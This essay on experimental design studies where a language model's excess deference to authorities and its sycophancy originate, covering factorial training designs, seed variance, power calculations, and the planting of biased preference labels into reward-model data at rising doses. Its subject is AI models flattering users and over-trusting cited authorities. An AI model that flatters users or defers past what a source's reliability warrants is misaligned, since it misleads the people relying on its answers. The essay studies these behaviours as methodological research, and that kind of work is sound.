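No published study seems to have crossed all four factors, but parts of the design exist. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a fully controlled pipeline for isolating what each training stage contributes to reasoning. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions from two news sources and varied how often the rest of the data agreed with each source. In every condition, the models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. Tice and colleagues pretrained one model on several corpora in 2026, a year after Itzhak and colleagues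 had dismissed doing so as costly and unrealistic.

The design has 16 combinations, or cells, and its 48 finished models need only 12 pretraining runs. Architecture and corpus define four kinds of base model, each pretrained with three seeds. Each of the 12 base models can then go through all four combinations of labels and objective. Comparing labels within one base model also cancels out whatever was peculiar to that pretraining run.

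Repeating only the later stages would take even less compute, but it would miss much of the random variation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models differ when only their seeds do. They pretrained five T5 networks at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each network for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often.

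### What to measure

Experiments should test every model in two ways. In the first test, the model answers questions with and without an endorsement. In the second, it judges two answers, one of which carries the endorsement in half the trials. Both tests are needed because a model might defer to the endorsement when it answers but not when it judges, or the reverse. The second test is simple for a reward model, because under the Bradley-Terry model a change in the gap between two answers' scores equals the change in the log-odds of preferring one to the other.

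The quantity of interest is the excess shift, the measured shift minus the shift that calibrated deference requires. A professor who is right on 80% of four-option questions warrants a shift of 2.48. If the model shifts by 4.48, the excess is 2.0, and the full shift would be warranted only if the professor were right about 97% of the time. When the model chooses between two answers, the 80% professor warrants a shift of only ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The researchers know the professor's accuracy in this experiment because they write the corpus, whereas in most tests of commercial models it is unknown.

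The warranted shift toward a stated majority also depends on whether its members judged independently or copied one another. The model has to learn from the corpus which kind of group it is reading about, because otherwise the excess over the warranted shift has no definite value.

The prompts must also contain the cue the researchers intended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote prompts that each used one assigned tactic, such as social authority or flattery, then had two language models look for the tactic without seeing the label. Both found it in 75.7% of a sample of 210 prompts, but they agreed that it was the dominant tactic in only 23.3%. Using fixed sentences that differ only in the speaker would avoid most of this problem.

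### A worked example

Suppose that researchers so far have one corpus and one objective, and cross two architectures with two sets of labels. These invented figures are the average excess shifts after a professor's endorsement:

| | Original labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| State-space model | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Balancing the labels lowers the excess by 0.9 in both architectures, and replacing the transformer lowers it by 0.2 with either set of labels. The interaction is the difference between the two label effects:

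$$(2.0 - 1.1) - (1.8 - 0.9) = 0$$

The effects are therefore additive. Of the transformer's original excess of 2.0, labels account for 0.9 and the choice of architecture for 0.2. The other 0.9 remains in the state-space model with balanced labels.

The four cells share a corpus, a set of SFT examples, an objective and a tokenizer. Any of these could be responsible for that remainder, so it can't simply be assigned to pretraining. The two architectures may also share a susceptibility, which would be part of the remainder because the 0.2 measures only the difference between them.

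The researchers could test the effect of the corpus by training the state-space model with balanced labels on the corpus with less trusting writers. If its excess fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the corpus would account for 0.8 of that 0.9. If the excess stayed at 0.9, the difference in how trusting the writers are wouldn't be the cause. The researchers would also have to train the models in the other three cells on this corpus, because the labels might have a smaller effect on a model that never learned to overrate professors.

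### How many runs it takes

These figures are averages over training runs, and the runs vary. Suppose the standard deviation between runs of the same cell is 0.3 and each cell has three separately trained models. The 95% interval is then 0.9 ± 0.4 for the label effect, which is clearly above zero, and 0.2 ± 0.4 for the architecture effect, which is compatible with no effect.

The interaction is twice as uncertain, at 0 ± 0.8. Even if the average label effect is exactly 0.9, the effect could be 1.3 in one architecture and 0.5 in the other. The experiment is too small to show that labels matter equally in both.

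To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two recipes at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In a two-by-two design, each main effect draws on all four cells, which halves the number per cell. Detecting an architecture effect of 0.2 would still take 18 runs per cell in the example, and an interaction of 0.2 would take 71.

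The estimate of $\sigma$ is itself uncertain. For speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculates that detecting a difference of 0.5 on a measure of unequal performance would take 5 runs per configuration for one comparison of groups and 94 for another. The paper estimates the spread from six runs and treats the results as accurate only to an order of magnitude. With six runs and normally distributed scores, the true $\sigma$ could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so the required number of runs could be 0.4 to 6 times the calculated number.

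More test questions don't solve this. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, separates the variation between training seeds from the variation between test maps and between repeated evaluations. With test questions in place of maps, the variance of a cell's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{question}}}{n_s n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_q n_r}$$

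for $n_s$ seeds, $n_q$ questions and $n_r$ repeats of each. The second term largely cancels when every cell answers the same questions, but only more training runs reduce the first. Repeating an evaluation reduces just the last term. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that 9 repeats per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement when scores vary by 1.5 points. Those are repeated tests of a finished agent, and say nothing about what a second training run would produce.

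The first term, variation between training runs, can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. Accuracy varied more between those runs than it did with any tested change to the data or recipe, while the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied. Because the spread can differ this much from one measure to another, the spread for deference has to be estimated from deference scores.

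*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run. This is a rough substitute when repeated training is too expensive, but it can't reveal a run that went wrong from the start.

A developer who has repaired a training recipe instead needs to know how often the repair fails. If $N$ runs all pass a test, the data rule out, with 90% confidence, any failure rate above $1 - 0.1^{1/N}$. Three clean runs rule out only rates above 54%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) calculates that bringing this limit below 10% takes 22 clean runs.

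### Planting a bias at rising doses

Researchers can run tests that need fewer resources by changing one factor in an existing training process. For example, they can add pairs of answers in which only the preferred answer cites an authority, train reward models with different numbers of these pairs, and measure how quickly each model learns to prefer answers that cite an authority.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with planted lists and bold text are the closest model for such a test. The effect leveled off early. Doubling the share of list pairs from 0.70% to 1.40% raised the list version's win rate only from 77.5% to 79.5%. When the researchers planted both formats at once, they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because bold text tended to dominate at equal shares. Expert titles and confident wording also often occur together, so a test should plant them separately and then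 jointly.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models for DPO on a Llama model that already used lists and bold text often. Both became more common no matter which reward model they used, including the one trained without planted pairs. Without that control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the planted pairs.

Direction can vary as well as dose. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, put the words "Yes, you are right." at the start of one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of training pairs. Among those pairs, the phrase appeared in the winner 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. They then tested whether adding it to the worse answer changed an ordinary reward model's accuracy. The differences, in percentage points, are:

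| Pairs with the phrase | In the winner 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

The labels determined the direction of the effect at every dose. Adding the phrase to the worse answer made that answer easier to reject when the phrase had appeared mostly in losing answers, and lowered accuracy when it had appeared mostly in winning ones. Accuracy also fell slightly in all three balanced cases, which might be chance or a small bias toward agreement that the labels didn't create. The effect doesn't grow steadily with the dose, and only repeated runs could show whether that is noise. The phrase concerns agreement with the user, but the same experiment could use "a leading professor confirms this" instead.

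Stock phrases look artificial, and a reward model may learn them more easily than a subtle preference. Experimenters could instead change only the labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) took real answer pairs and marked the longer answer as the winner throughout a fifth of the data, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In a second dataset, it reversed 4.17% of labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. It made these changes to test a method for tracing a known bias back to the examples that introduced it. The same procedure would work for answers that cite authorities.

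An experiment that plants a bias also needs a reference model trained without it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) compares each reward model with one trained on the same kind of data before sycophancy was added. In the worst case, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as a random model's.

Planting biased labels shows that they are sufficient to create a bias, and roughly how many it takes. Whether real labels did so depends on how often real datasets mark a response that invokes authority as better when it isn't, which nobody seems to have counted. With that count, a researcher could use the dose-response curve to estimate how much bias to expect.

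### Reversing, shuffling and balancing labels

Blank and colleagues reversed every label to show that preference data can cause sycophancy. But comparing two models trained in opposite directions can't show what training would have done without a consistent preference in the data.

A third model trained on shuffled labels fills that gap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes DPO experiments on small Mistral and Gemma models. One version rewarded disagreement with users who were wrong. The placebo version used the same prompts and the same amount of training, but with the winner of each pair picked at random. Each question also appeared twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. A test of authority preference would need professors who are sometimes right, for the same reason.

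Balancing removes the association between a cue and winning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define the ideal outcome as counterfactual invariance. If $T(z)$ is a prompt and answer with version $z$ of some irrelevant feature, then the reward should satisfy

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A reward model with this property gives an answer the same score with a professor's name, a student's name or no name.

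That is often too strict for sources. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the user tentatively suggests the correct answer, and "Yes, you are right." appears in the winner 80% of the time. Within that dataset, the phrase is therefore evidence for the better answer. Ignoring it still makes sense because it is easy to add to a bad answer, but ignoring a reliable professor would itself be a bias.

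Two kinds of balanced data would therefore be useful. In the first, the cue appears equally often in winners and losers, which tests whether the labels cause the bias. In the second, the cue appears in winners as often as the source's reliability warrants, which is closer to what a developer should want. Reducing the measured shift is an improvement only while the shift is larger than the source's reliability warrants.

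### One dataset, several base models

Training reward models in the same way from different starting networks shows how much of a preference comes from the starting network. Christian and colleagues found an inherited preference this way, and note that removing several at once may take more data than removing the one they tracked. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used cross-tuned models to make a similar comparison for instruction tuning.

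The comparison needs a baseline, because reward models disagree even when they are built on networks that differ only in their pretraining seed. A gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma should count as evidence about either company's training text or design only if it exceeds the gap between two seeds of the same network. This baseline is rarely available for public models.

Most public models also differ in both architecture and training data, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Merrill and colleagues warn that comparisons between their hybrid and models with other architectures are less informative because those models were trained on different data. Nemotron-H, one of the closest in design, was trained on 2.5 times as many tokens. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are a better pair for an experiment on architecture, though each comes from a single main training run.

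### Changing β or the objective

Varying β with a fixed reward model is probably the easiest way to separate an assistant's starting preference from what the reward adds. In ideal training, the log-odds of one answer over another change linearly with β. The intercept is the starting model's preference, and the slope is the reward gap between the two answers. If the log-odds of quoting a professor are 0.6 at β = 1, 1.0 at β = 3 and 1.4 at β = 5, the slope is 0.2 and the intercept is 0.4. The starting model therefore already quoted the professor about 60% of the time, and at β = 5 the reward contributes 1.0 of the 1.4.

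The slope still combines what the labels taught the reward model with what it inherited, and real training may bend the line.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the training objective. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Three base models went through five training paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. The study concerns consensus among those who supply the training data, and its main tests didn't involve expert endorsements or stated majorities.

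On questions that the training covered, every training path exaggerated the majority's share in the data. The path mattered more than the base model or the groups. Paths that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the majority less than those that ended with SFT or DPO. Even SFT exaggerated it, although a model that perfectly minimised its prediction error would only reproduce the proportions in the data, so the theory of optimisation does not fully explain real training. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to those proportions.

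On questions that the training didn't cover, the models' preferences also shifted with the data, but by less. They hardly shifted further once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. A dose-response test that used only heavily biased data could therefore wrongly suggest that the degree of bias doesn't matter.

### Removing a bias does not reveal its origin

Reducing a bias through further training doesn't show what caused it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy fell in Google's PaLM models after extra fine-tuning taught them that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. That result would be expected whether the sycophancy came from pretraining, instruction tuning or both. Both may have contributed, since the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than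 its base model did.

Failure to remove a bias by retraining is also weak evidence about its cause. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama 3.1 8B different political preferences through SFT, then tried to remove them. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data always restored neutrality. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it had started, and a strong preference disappeared only when most of the new answers came from the opposing group. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of data restored neutrality.

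In the full experiment, each set of labels should be the first preference data its models are trained on. If a researcher applied DPO with balanced labels to a model that already overrated professors, and the bias survived, the researcher could not tell whether it came from pretraining or from earlier post-training.

### When causes multiply

Unlike the effects in the worked example, which add, the effects of labels and optimisation strength multiply. In ideal training, the reward contributes β times the score gap, so a gap of 0.4 at β = 5 contributes 2.0. Balanced labels would remove all 2.0, and so would setting β to zero, so adding the two contributions gives twice the bias. The 2.0 therefore can't be divided into a share due to labels and a share due to optimisation strength, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and height.

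Architecture and data can interact too. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares a transformer with Mamba-2 on two kinds of prediction task. The transformer did better when all the earlier examples were equally informative, with Mamba-2's excess error 1.9 times as large. Mamba-2 did better when recent examples mattered more. If deference to experts also depends on both architecture and data, a transformer might overrate experts more than a state-space model after training on one corpus and less after training on another.

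An experiment can still answer a narrower question, which is how much the bias would change if a developer altered this one factor and left the rest of the current recipe alone. That is usually what a developer needs to know. The answer may not apply to another company's recipe, though, so a study should report the result for every combination of factors tested as well as the averages.

### Base models and small models

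A base model may show no bias because it can't do the test, so researchers should first check that it can pick the better answer without any cue. Even a valid score near zero doesn't rule out pretraining as the cause. On one test of belief bias, Itzhak and colleagues measured scores of 0.04 for base Olmo and −0.03 for base T5. After each developer's own fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 for Olmo and 0.50 for T5. Results from cross-tuned models, in which each base model was fine-tuned on the other's data, suggest that the opposite signs came largely from the base models, even though the base scores barely differed.

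The same difficulty is worse with small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Models of every size did no better than chance on several of the harder tests. Even on easier tests, models of the same size with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size. Gender bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute mostly to unreliable tests. Models this small cannot judge essays, so the full experiment would have to use arithmetic or invented facts.

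Model size also affects how much seeds matter. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds first grow more alike and then drift apart. Larger models later converge again, but the smallest never do. Variation between seeds might therefore hide an effect in small models that would be detectable in large ones.

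There is some reason to trust results from small models, because van der Wal and colleagues found that networks' representations of grammar and meaning developed along similar paths at every size. Deference may be harder to predict from small models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models learned to trust marked definitions, but this was hard to detect in small models, and the effect of post-training in De Marez and colleagues' study also depended on size. Running the main cells at three sizes, with the largest above a billion parameters, would at least show whether each factor's effect stays in the same direction as models grow.
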